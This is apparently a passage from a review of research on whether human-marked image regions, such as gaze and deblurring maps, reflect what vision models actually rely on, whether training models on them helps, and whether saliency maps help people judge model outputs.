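Müller and colleagues suggest that fragmentation lowered the network's accuracy. Their gaze regions were often separate blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore but which may have disrupted the network. To test this, they propose breaking up regions from an attribution method into similar blobs and checking whether accuracy falls. They also propose dimming the image gradually where people looked less, which would remove the sharp edges.

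Fragmentation is a plausible cause, but it only partly fits the results. The researchers describe the blobs as widely spread mainly for indoor scenes and landscapes, but the gap between gaze and drawing was largest for objects. For lighthouses, the gap could be due more to some people looking at nearby boats, or to gaze covering a few points on the tower while a drawing covers its full height.

Gaze did much better in a 2021 study of birds by Rong, Xu, Akata and Kasneci. As Müller and colleagues describe it, people had to say which of two very similar species a close-up showed, and a network then classified the regions they had looked at. The network did well with a smaller area when the regions came from gaze than when they came from attribution methods.

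The procedure encouraged people to look at the features that distinguish one species from another. Stefani and colleagues, who reuse the recordings, explain that 25 people without any special knowledge of birds first compared photographs of two species and looked for the differences. The participants then saw a single bird for three seconds and had to classify it. Someone who has just noticed that two species differ in the beak will look at the beak. Telling a desert from an office, by contrast, doesn't require finding one small feature.

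The two studies also tested different things, because Rong and her colleagues trained a new network to classify the regions, while Müller and colleagues used the network that the saliency maps explained. The new network's success shows that the gaze regions contain evidence of the species but, as with ROAR's retraining test, it doesn't show that the original network used that evidence.

### Deblurring maps on a vision-language model

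*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) compared human maps directly with attention maps by testing them on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. The human maps were the deblurring maps that Das and colleagues collected. Shen kept only the open-ended questions that had maps from at least three people, and averaged the maps for each question.

GLIMPSE is also the name of Shen's method, which builds on Chefer and colleagues' simplified way of combining attention weights with gradients. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, instead of averaging the heads equally. It also gives more weight to later layers and to layers with large gradients. It then combines the maps for all the words of the answer, weighting each word by the model's confidence in it and by how closely it relates to the question.

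For both deletion and insertion, Shen measured how likely the model found its original answer, and he started insertion from a blurred image. He rescaled the results so that 1 stands for the full image and 0 for the blurred one, and averaged them over the first 5%, 15% or 30% of patches. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion:

| Map | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
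|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map | 0.852 | 0.707 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.344 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.718 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.276 | 0.424 |
| Chefer's simplified method, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.170 | 0.321 |
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.872 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.124 | 0.251 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.032 | 0.133 |

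The human maps did best in every column. Raw attention, averaged over all layers and over the words of the answer, did much worse. Rollout's top 5% of patches had a negative insertion score, meaning that the answer was less likely with those patches restored than with the whole image blurred.

This is good evidence that people can mark regions that matter to a model, and can do so better than the model's attention weights. It is less clear how much better, because the insertion test closely resembles the way people made the maps. Das and colleagues asked people to sharpen just enough of a blurred image for someone else to answer the question, and the insertion test sharpens a blurred image until the model can answer. The human maps' lead over GLIMPSE at 30% is indeed larger on insertion (0.078) than on deletion (0.028).

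Shen's comparison also lacks a control map that doesn't depend on the question, such as a blob in the middle of every image. Das and colleagues had found that their human maps tended to highlight the centre, so a central blob might have scored well too.

### Maps that differ but score alike

GLIMPSE and the human maps have almost the same deletion score at 5% (0.855 and 0.852), but the rank correlation between them averages only 0.250. That correlation covers the whole image. The maps agree better on the most important areas, where GLIMPSE's values were about one standard deviation above its average. Still, two maps can rank most of an image quite differently and get nearly equal scores, so a map that scores like the human maps doesn't necessarily mark the same evidence.

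The degree of agreement also depends on how researchers compute the model's regions. When Shen removed GLIMPSE's extra weight for later layers, the rank correlation with human maps fell from 0.250 to −0.167, although the model and its answers were the same. A researcher who used only that version would have concluded that the model and people use different parts of the image. Shen also chose GLIMPSE's settings partly by how well the results matched the human maps, so some of the agreement may come from tuning.

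In some of Shen's examples, the model answered correctly while GLIMPSE marked evidence that people had not. For a question about the type of court a tennis player was on, people had uncovered the player, while GLIMPSE marked the orange surface and the lines. For a question about whether a crew was rowing forwards or backwards, people had uncovered the boat, and GLIMPSE marked the oars and the splash.

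Shen concludes that the model had found different but equally good evidence. This is plausible, since the colour of the ground, unlike the player, shows that a court is clay. But the conclusion relies on GLIMPSE being right about these two images. Hiding the player in one copy of the photograph and the surface in another would show which one the answer depended on.

### A region can be enough without being what the model used

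Suppose a photograph shows a lighthouse on a rocky coast, and people outline the whole lighthouse. Two invented networks both give the label "lighthouse" a probability of 0.90. A researcher then shows them parts of the photograph:

| Part shown | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the outlined lighthouse | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only the lantern | 0.87 | 0.30 |
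| Everything except the lighthouse | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The outline is sufficient for both networks, since each still recognises the lighthouse when nothing else is visible. But Network 1 uses only the lantern, so most of the outlined area contributes nothing. Network 2 can recognise the scene from either the tower or the coast, so hiding the lighthouse hardly changes its output. The people may have recognised the lighthouse by its height and shape, in which case the outline scores well even though they and the two networks all used different strategies.

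The experiment with 5% of each photograph tested only sufficiency, like the second row of this table. It shows that the drawn regions contain enough evidence for the network to include the correct label in its top five predictions for many lighthouses and windmills. It doesn't show that the network relied on all of a drawn region, or on that region alone, when given the full photograph.

Insertion tests also mainly measure whether a region is enough for the model to make its prediction, while deletion tests measure whether the model can make it without that region. Human maps did relatively better on insertion in both Liu and colleagues' study of detectors and Shen's study of a vision-language model. We would expect this if people mark enough evidence for someone to recognise the object but don't know which part of it the model needs.

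To find out what a model relies on, a researcher has to hide the outlined region as well as show it, then repeat both tests with smaller parts of the region. Even if the model and people need exactly the same area, they may use different features of it. A network could identify the tower by its red and white stripes, while people identify it by its shape. No map of the original photograph can reveal this difference, but repainting the tower a single colour would.

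### Similar predictions from different regions

Two models that predict human judgements about equally well may not both use the evidence people use. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether such models use the same evidence as each other.

The study used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. It trained a small network on top of each of six existing vision networks, which were left unchanged, to predict the average rating. It did this ten times per network, with a different random start and a different split of the images each time. The correlation between the predictions and the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because the raters disagreed with one another, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82.

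For each network, Grad-CAM maps from its ten versions were very similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. The researchers had expected some of this stability because the versions shared all the layers that process the image.

The Grad-CAM maps agreed much less between networks. When the researchers instead masked small squares of the image and recorded how the predicted rating changed, the average correlation between networks was close to zero. The exception was VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of the same design, which had an average correlation of 0.35.

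These two networks also relied on image quality to predict the authenticity ratings, which was possible because people's ratings of authenticity and quality were closely related (a correlation of 0.84). After the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), and the other four networks' predictions had a weak one (0.15 to 0.24).

Nobody marked regions in this study, so it applies to human-marked regions only by analogy. But it shows why matching behaviour is weak evidence of a shared strategy. If several networks predict people's ratings about equally well but depend on different parts of the image, they can't all be using the parts that people use.

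The networks may differ less than the near-zero correlation suggests. The masking maps took so long to compute that they came from only one version of each network, and they were less smooth than the Grad-CAM maps. Both make a low correlation more likely. The networks were also only moderately accurate, so their ratings of the same image could differ considerably.

### Similarity to gaze reported as fidelity

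Some studies call a saliency map faithful because it resembles human gaze, without testing what the model used. Stefani and colleagues compared a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next. They use "fidelity" to mean the match between saliency maps and human gaze, which they measured on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They did not test the models by hiding or restoring parts of the images.

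They state that a model isn't better simply because it resembles people, but they also conclude that freezing a transformer's pretrained layers "improves interpretability" for medical images, because its maps then overlapped more with a radiologist's gaze.

They used several measures of similarity. One, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scales each map so that its values add up to 1 and compares the two distributions. Its highest value, 1, means the maps are identical. Another is the ordinary correlation between the maps. These are the results on 107 test X-rays:

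| Network and map | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity to gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, fully trained | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Transformer, frozen layers | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Freezing made the transformer's maps more similar to gaze on the first measure but less similar on the second, and accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Vision Mamba had the lowest accuracy and the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity, but its correlation with gaze was practically zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that its map highlights the right places but gives them the wrong weights.

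A high similarity score may only reflect that both maps are spread out, since two spread-out maps overlap whatever they show. Suppose a radiologist's gaze is split 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 across the four quarters of a film, and a model's map is split 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Their Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.99, but their correlation is zero, because the model's map is no higher on average where the radiologist looked more. Scoring a completely even map against the radiologist's gaze would show how much of a high score comes from spread alone.

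Similarity to gaze also depends on the attribution method, so it can't be treated as a property of the network alone. Score-CAM weights the feature maps by the model's scores on masked images, while Grad-CAM uses gradients. In the two rows for ResNet-50, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised the Jensen-Shannon similarity by 0.19, slightly more than freezing the transformer did. The network and its predictions were the same in both rows, so the whole gain came from the change of method.

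## What happens when a model is trained to look where people look?

A heatmap depends on both the model and the attribution method that produces it, so researchers can adjust either one to make heatmaps match human regions. Fitting only the attribution method to human data changes the heatmaps but not the model. If researchers instead train the model until its attention weights or gradients match the human regions, the evidence it uses may change too.

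The difference matters for the classifier that relied on a hospital marker. Suppose engineers train a flexible attribution method on radiologists' outlines until its heatmaps cover the lesion. The classifier is unchanged, so hiding the marker would still lower its score far more than hiding the lesion would. The heatmaps would look better but be more misleading about what the classifier relies on. If the engineers retrained the classifier instead, it might come to rely on the lesion, which they could check by hiding each region again.

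### Fitting the heatmap and leaving the model alone

Liu and colleagues had found gaze maps to be more faithful to object detectors than to classifiers. In a second study, they used the same gaze data to tune an attribution method called HAG-XAI. Like FullGrad-CAM, it multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, but it adds eight adjustable numbers. Four scale the positive and negative values of the gradients and activations. The other four set the strength and width of two blurs, one for the gradients and one for the finished map. The researchers fitted these numbers to make the heatmaps resemble gaze and did not change the networks' weights.

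The correlation between the fitted maps and gaze was above 0.7 for both detectors on new street scenes. For the classifiers, it was above 0.7 when the gaze came from people explaining a label.

For classifiers, the fitted maps were slightly less faithful than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in most comparisons. For detectors, they were more faithful than the other gradient-based maps, except on Faster R-CNN's deletion score, which the researchers again discount.

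The researchers also switched parts of the method on and off for the detectors:

| Steps added to the heatmap | Yolo-v5s: correlation with gaze | Yolo-v5s: insertion score | Faster R-CNN: correlation with gaze | Faster R-CNN: insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.056 |
| Blurring | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.64 | 0.132 |
| Blurring and object scaling | 0.69 | 0.082 | 0.72 | 0.131 |
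| All steps | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.72 | 0.129 |

Blurring produces nearly all of the gain in faithfulness, and an ordinary blur chosen without gaze data might have achieved much of it. Object scaling gives small vehicles more weight, because people searching a scene tend to look at small objects more. For Faster R-CNN, this scaling raised the correlation with gaze from 0.64 to 0.72 but left the insertion score almost unchanged, so the maps became more plausible without becoming more faithful.

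The fitting also turned negative gradients positive. Because Faster R-CNN's activations are never negative, a negative gradient marks evidence against a vehicle, but the fitted map shows it as evidence for one. People look at both kinds of evidence, so their gaze cannot be used to tell the two apart.

The fitted settings still scored higher than ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 everyday photographs from another dataset, though the difference was modest (0.133 against 0.109 on insertion).

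HAG-XAI has only eight adjustable parameters, so it still has to build every map from the detector's or classifier's own activations and gradients. A large network trained to produce human-like heatmaps could instead learn to predict gaze from the photograph alone, and would then produce the same map for every classifier.

### Adding human regions to the training loss

To change the model itself, researchers usually add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

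L = L_task + λ · D(S, G)

L_task penalises wrong predictions, D measures the mismatch between the model's saliency map S and the human region G, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. If S consists of attention weights a and people have given the same areas importance scores g, a common choice for the mismatch is one minus their cosine similarity:

D = 1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

This is zero when the attention weights are proportional to the human scores.

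A network can reduce the mismatch between its map and the human region by basing its predictions on that region, or by changing the map while its predictions still depend on the old evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter adversarially trained text networks that had nearly the same outputs as the originals but very different attention weights. A better match after training therefore doesn't show that the model has changed its evidence. Only a removal test on the retrained model can show that.

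Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, ran such a test. Their loss uses the model's Grad-CAM map and a mask of the object:

L = cross-entropy + λ(β − α)

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, α is the heatmap's average value inside the mask, and β is its average value outside. Suppose a mask covers two of four patches. If the heatmap is 0.2 and 0.4 inside the mask and 0.8 and 0.6 outside, then α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and the added penalty, β − α, is 0.4. If training changes these values to 0.9 and 0.7 inside and 0.1 in both patches outside, the penalty falls to −0.7. Some earlier methods penalised only β, so a heatmap could shrink to a small part of the object without increasing the penalty.

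The researchers trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of cat and dog breeds, and photographs of flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a version that took its target regions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLIP regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place.

| CAMAL compared with | Area under deletion curve | Area under insertion curve | Higher average accuracy |
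|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher | 16 of 18 cases |
| Training on CLIP regions | 39% lower | 35.3% higher | 9 of 18 cases |

Alignment improved far more than anything else. The researchers measured it as the area that the heatmap and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover together. On the pet photographs, it rose from 11% to 67% for a ResNet and from 8% to 80% for a vision transformer.

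Faithfulness also improved, by 13.6% and 6.4% over ordinary training. The paper's headline figure of over 35% is the gain over training on CLIP regions. This larger gap implies that training on CLIP regions made the heatmaps less faithful than they were with no region supervision.

Even the gain over ordinary training may be partly due to the shape of the maps. CAMAL's heatmaps cover whole objects, and removal tests tend to give solid blocks better scores. The networks being compared were also trained differently, so they may respond differently to blanked-out areas. Testing each network with shifted copies of its own heatmaps would help to separate these effects from a real change in faithfulness.

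CAMAL was usually more accurate than ordinary training, in one case by 12 percentage points on the ultrasound scans. But it beat the version trained on CLIP regions in only half the cases, even though that version's heatmaps hardly overlapped with the objects. If poor regions help accuracy about as much as good ones, the gain may not come from the model looking in the right place.

### Rewarding a vision-language model for looking inside the box

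*Saliency-R1* uses reinforcement learning to train a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model writes several responses to each question, giving its reasoning before its answer, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A response gets one reward for a correct answer, another for following the required format, and a third equal to the share of the model's saliency map's mass that falls inside a human-drawn box.

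The map estimates how much each image token contributed directly to the words of the answer by multiplying the attention weights by the values they scale. To follow the contributions through the written reasoning, it multiplies the reasoning's attention to the image by the answer's attention to the reasoning. The training set had 8,080 questions, each with a box around the relevant part of the image.

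| Model | Share of map inside the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the saliency reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the gain in alignment therefore came without any reward for looking inside the box.

The saliency reward raised average performance on nine benchmarks by 1.5% compared with the same training without it. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, scored only 0.6% below the full method. Every version of this reward used real boxes, so these results don't show whether the boxes' position mattered. The boxes may have taught the model where to look, and training with randomly placed boxes would test this.

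The effect on faithfulness is unknown. *Saliency-R1* treats overlap with the boxes as a measure of faithfulness, but overlap measures plausibility. Its deletion and insertion tests compare the new map with other attribution methods on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before the saliency training. They support the choice of map, which did best on deletion, but they can't show whether the trained model's answers depend more on the boxed areas. The map also leaves out indirect contributions, so evidence that reaches the answer indirectly doesn't affect the reward.

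### Random regions worked just as well

The main objection to this kind of training comes from *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). VQA is visual question answering, the task for which Das and colleagues collected their deblurring maps. Models for this task often learn which answers are common. If most sports questions in the training data have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the photograph.

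The benchmark VQA-CPv2 penalises this habit by making different answers common in the test questions. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points by training models to be more sensitive to regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with regions that people had considered irrelevant, and with random ones:

| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
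|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of region were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, in which the extra loss stopped the model from fitting its training data so closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. The looser fit helped when the common answers changed between training and test, but on a dataset where they stayed the same, test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method.

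To check this explanation, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% when they applied this loss to 1% of the training data.

The objection concerns accuracy rather than alignment. Models trained on the relevant regions found relevant regions more often than the other versions did, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

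*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports a loosely similar result for newer models that reason about images. Its training method hides parts of the image, and hiding random parts worked better than choosing them by their content, though neither approach used regions marked by people.

### Later tests with better controls

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and tried to get more out of the human regions. Their models, like those in the earlier study, receive a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels. VisFIS adds four aims to the usual training:

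- The model should answer correctly when it receives only the relevant objects.
- It should be uncertain when it receives only the irrelevant ones.
- Its saliency map should give irrelevant objects scores near zero.
- The map should resemble the human scores.

The researchers tested it on computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI), on photographs with automatically generated questions (GQA), and on the photographs with deblurring maps (VQA-HAT). These are the accuracies when the common answers changed:

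| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with relevant regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Regularisation alone can't explain these gains, because models trained with random regions did worse than models trained normally. But that control is harsh because it teaches a model to be uncertain when it sees objects that may contain the answer. Hiding random objects is a fairer comparison, and VisFIS still beat it by 1.9 to 4.7 points. VisFIS also slightly raised accuracy when the common answers stayed the same, whereas HINT and SCR lowered it. Most older methods, including HINT and SCR, did no better than training without human regions.

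More human-like maps do not fully explain the gains in accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.29 between the model's map and the relevant regions. Adding only an objective to resemble the human scores raised the correlation to 0.37 and accuracy to 41.6%. The full method reached 43.8% accuracy, but its correlation was 0.23, lower than with ordinary training.

Ying and colleagues then sorted 4 million predictions by how faithful their saliency maps were. Among the most faithful maps, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the map closely matched the relevant regions, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Among the least faithful maps, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a plausible map counts in a model's favor only if it is also faithful.

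Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found another reason the older methods had failed. If a question asks about a cow that the object detector has labelled as a horse, training the model to rely on that object can't teach it to find cows, even though the box is in the right place. Only 30% of the GQA training questions came with all the relevant objects correctly described.

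Reich and Schultz therefore corrected the missing or wrong objects in the training data. They tested the models on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant, again with different common answers:

| Training method | Detector's objects | Corrected objects |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant regions | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Matching attention weights | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
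| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With the detector's own objects, matching attention weights to the relevant regions slightly lowered accuracy. With corrected objects, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

The table has no row for random regions, but another comparison partly makes up for this. When the researchers chose relevant objects by position alone, on average more than half of the selected objects were irrelevant. Choosing by content as well raised accuracy for all four methods, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, so the quality of the regions mattered, though only slightly for HINT and SCR.

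These results are less encouraging for regions that people mark while solving a task. GQA identifies the relevant objects from the program that generated each question, not from where people looked. On the deblurring maps, corrected objects did not consistently help, and better use of the relevant objects did not reliably improve accuracy. Reich and Schultz point out that these photographs have sparser object labels and that the questions often require common sense, so it is unclear whether the maps caused these results.

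### Scoring agreement and faithfulness apart

A shuffled control can also test where a gain in alignment comes from. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on recordings of where people looked, and a control on the same recordings paired with the wrong images. The properly trained model matched human gaze better than the control on all five measures, which cover only plausibility. The model had therefore learned something about where people look in particular images, beyond general habits such as looking near the centre.

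Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, measured agreement with a chosen target separately from faithfulness. Their vision transformer gives an importance score to each of 49 patches as it classifies an image, so it needs no separate attribution method. It learns both tasks from a weighted loss:

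L = αL_cls + (1 − α)L_exp

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, L_cls penalises wrong classifications, and L_exp is the average squared difference between the model's patch scores and the target scores, once both are on the same scale. The target scores can come from human annotators, but in the experiments they came from Kernel SHAP, an attribution method that hides many random sets of patches and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output.

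The researchers trained one copy of the model with these explanations and another without, and subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. They called the difference an explainability vector. Adding 0.7 times this vector to a classifier trained on another dataset gave it the ability to explain its outputs, without any example explanations for that dataset. These are the averages over ten datasets:

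| Measure | Before adding the vector | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Rank correlation with target | −0.145 | 0.200 |
| Overlap of top ten patches with target | 0.076 | 0.279 |

The target is noisy, so an overlap of 0.279 is better than it looks. A second run of Kernel SHAP on the same classifier, with the same number of masks, reached only 0.211.

To test faithfulness, Yoshikawa and colleagues hid patches and measured the effect on the changed model's predictions. They used four scores on each of ten datasets. The model's explanations beat a random ranking in all 40 comparisons and matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36.

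They also trained a vector on explanations assigned to the wrong images. It recovered 96% of the improvement in rank correlation but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from patterns shared across the target maps, while finding the top patch depended more on the image.

Kernel SHAP's scores describe what a classifier responds to, so training a model to imitate them should tend to make its explanations faithful. Human outlines contain no information about what the classifier responds to. A model trained on radiologists' outlines could learn to give the lesion high patch scores, and so match the outlines very well, while its classification still depended on the hospital marker. The good faithfulness results with Kernel SHAP therefore may not hold for models trained on human targets, which would need their own removal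 tests.

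## Which regions help the people who see them?

People usually look at a heatmap to help them make a decision, such as a radiologist deciding whether a patient is ill or an engineer deciding whether a classifier is safe to release. Whether the heatmap helps depends largely on the decision.

### Four tasks

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "lighthouse", and a heatmap highlights the water around the tower. Someone who sees the map might be trying to do any of these things:

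- **Classify the image:** decide what the photograph shows.
- **Judge the answer:** decide whether "lighthouse" is correct.
- **Predict the model:** work out which label the classifier will give to the next photograph.
- **Find a bias:** notice that the classifier relies on water.

An explanation map adds nothing when the task is to recognise a lighthouse in an image, since anyone can see the tower, but it could be very useful when the task is to understand the model. Müller's review of 68 user studies therefore separates tasks about the image from tasks about the model. Judging the model's answer falls somewhere between the two, because a viewer who recognises the lighthouse only has to compare it with the label.

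### What the 68 studies found

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. A benefit appeared in 55% of these, no effect in 70% and a cost in 30%. The figures overlap because one study can report all three, for different conditions or measures, so they are not the odds that a map will help. The pattern across tasks is more informative:

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
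| Finding a model's bias | Usually helped |
| Learning how a model tells similar leaves apart | Helped |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart oneself | Helped |
| Predicting whether a model is right | Mixed |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar classes | Did not help |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult or specialist images | Rarely helped |

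The evidence that maps help people is most consistent for finding biases. People who saw maps were more likely to report that a model relied on an artefact and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, but they did not reject the biased models completely. In interviews, professional developers described using maps to form and test guesses about what a model relied on, though some stopped looking for other faults once a few examples seemed to reveal one.

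Müller explains that saliency maps show only where the evidence is, so they help when location is the hard part. People estimating the age of a face already know where to look but not how to turn wrinkles into a number of years, and maps did not help them. Maps also did not help people learn which of two similar fox species a classifier would choose, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. Experienced chess players, who need to know which squares matter, chose better moves with one kind of map. Two other kinds led them to choose worse moves by highlighting too few or too many squares.

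Under this explanation, saliency maps could still help people find targets, a benefit the review could not test. Research on visual inspection has repeatedly found that correctly marking a target helps people detect it. Müller had to exclude the studies of target detection with saliency maps because they did not separate the effect of the map from the effect of having any AI help. The poor results for classifying images may therefore not apply to a radiologist searching for a tiny fracture.

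Whether maps help also depends on whether the model is right. In tasks about the model, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present, but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

Several studies found little difference between the effects of good and bad maps. For example, people estimated ages about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), however, describes an experiment in which people had to predict a classifier's output. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, computed without the classifier, and predicted its output less accurately than people who saw no explanation. A map's faithfulness probably matters more when people are trying to learn about the model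 than when they can answer by looking at the photograph.

Plain saliency maps were less helpful than an extended version or another type of explanation, such as similar example images, in 76% of the 25 studies that made the comparison. Some caution is needed because about half of the reviewed publications used their user study to promote a new technique, and only 53% of the studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

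### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested the task of judging an answer. They showed 320 people an image, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
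- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest
- a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object and takes no account of the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the same label

The images came from ImageNet and from Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. A third of each image pool had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network.

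| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, no heatmap made much difference. On dogs, extremal perturbation and the similar images both made people significantly worse at judging the labels. Because two thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group judging dogs. People were evidently too willing to accept a breed name they could not check.

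The researchers also estimated how people would do on unaltered images in their natural proportions, where most labels are correct. For ImageNet, automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8%. People shown the salient-object map also beat the automatic rule, by at least about six points. Since that map contains no information about the classifier, much of the heatmaps' gain may have come from drawing people's eyes to the object.

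For dogs, the automatic rule scored 81.1%. People who saw only the confidence score or any of the heatmaps did worse, and only the group that saw similar images did better, at 82.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether localisation scores predicted people's accuracy, using 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. People often accepted a correct label even when the heatmap missed the object.

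The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because some images had as few as two viewers per explanation, and the resulting noise in accuracy lowers the measured correlation. But a strong correlation would also have been a concern, because all the labels in this comparison were correct, so accuracy was the share of people who accepted them. If well-placed heatmaps make people accept labels, they will do so even when the labels are wrong.

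In a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw the similar images were also right more often (76.7% of the time) than the five who saw Grad-CAM (68.0%).

The choice of examples also affects how critical people are of a model's errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with examples selected using image features. People rated how correct the model's predictions seemed. With the selected examples, they rated wrong predictions lower (2.49, against 2.83 with ordinary neighbours), while their ratings of correct predictions hardly changed (4.33 and 4.35).

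### Liking an explanation

People can value an explanation that does not improve their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) tested how well people could check whether software had correctly aligned two-dimensional images with three-dimensional ones. They were right 54.7% of the time working alone, about 71% with an AI's verdict, and 68.1% with the verdict and an explanation. Yet they reported more trust and found the AI more helpful when it came with explanations.

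Studies that collect only opinions can show which maps people prefer, but a convincing map for a wrong label would also earn a high rating. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

Other recent studies do give people a task, but it only tests whether they can read the map. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and named the object the model was focusing on. This can show that one method's maps are clearer than another's, but not whether a clear map would help anyone judge the model's answers.

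*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests how a heatmap's accuracy affects its usefulness. Participants predict how a simulated AI will classify a time series, using a heatmap that overlaps by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that determines the label. The researchers built the AI's rule, so they know exactly how wrong each heatmap is. The same design would work with photographs containing planted evidence.

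### The right object and the wrong answer

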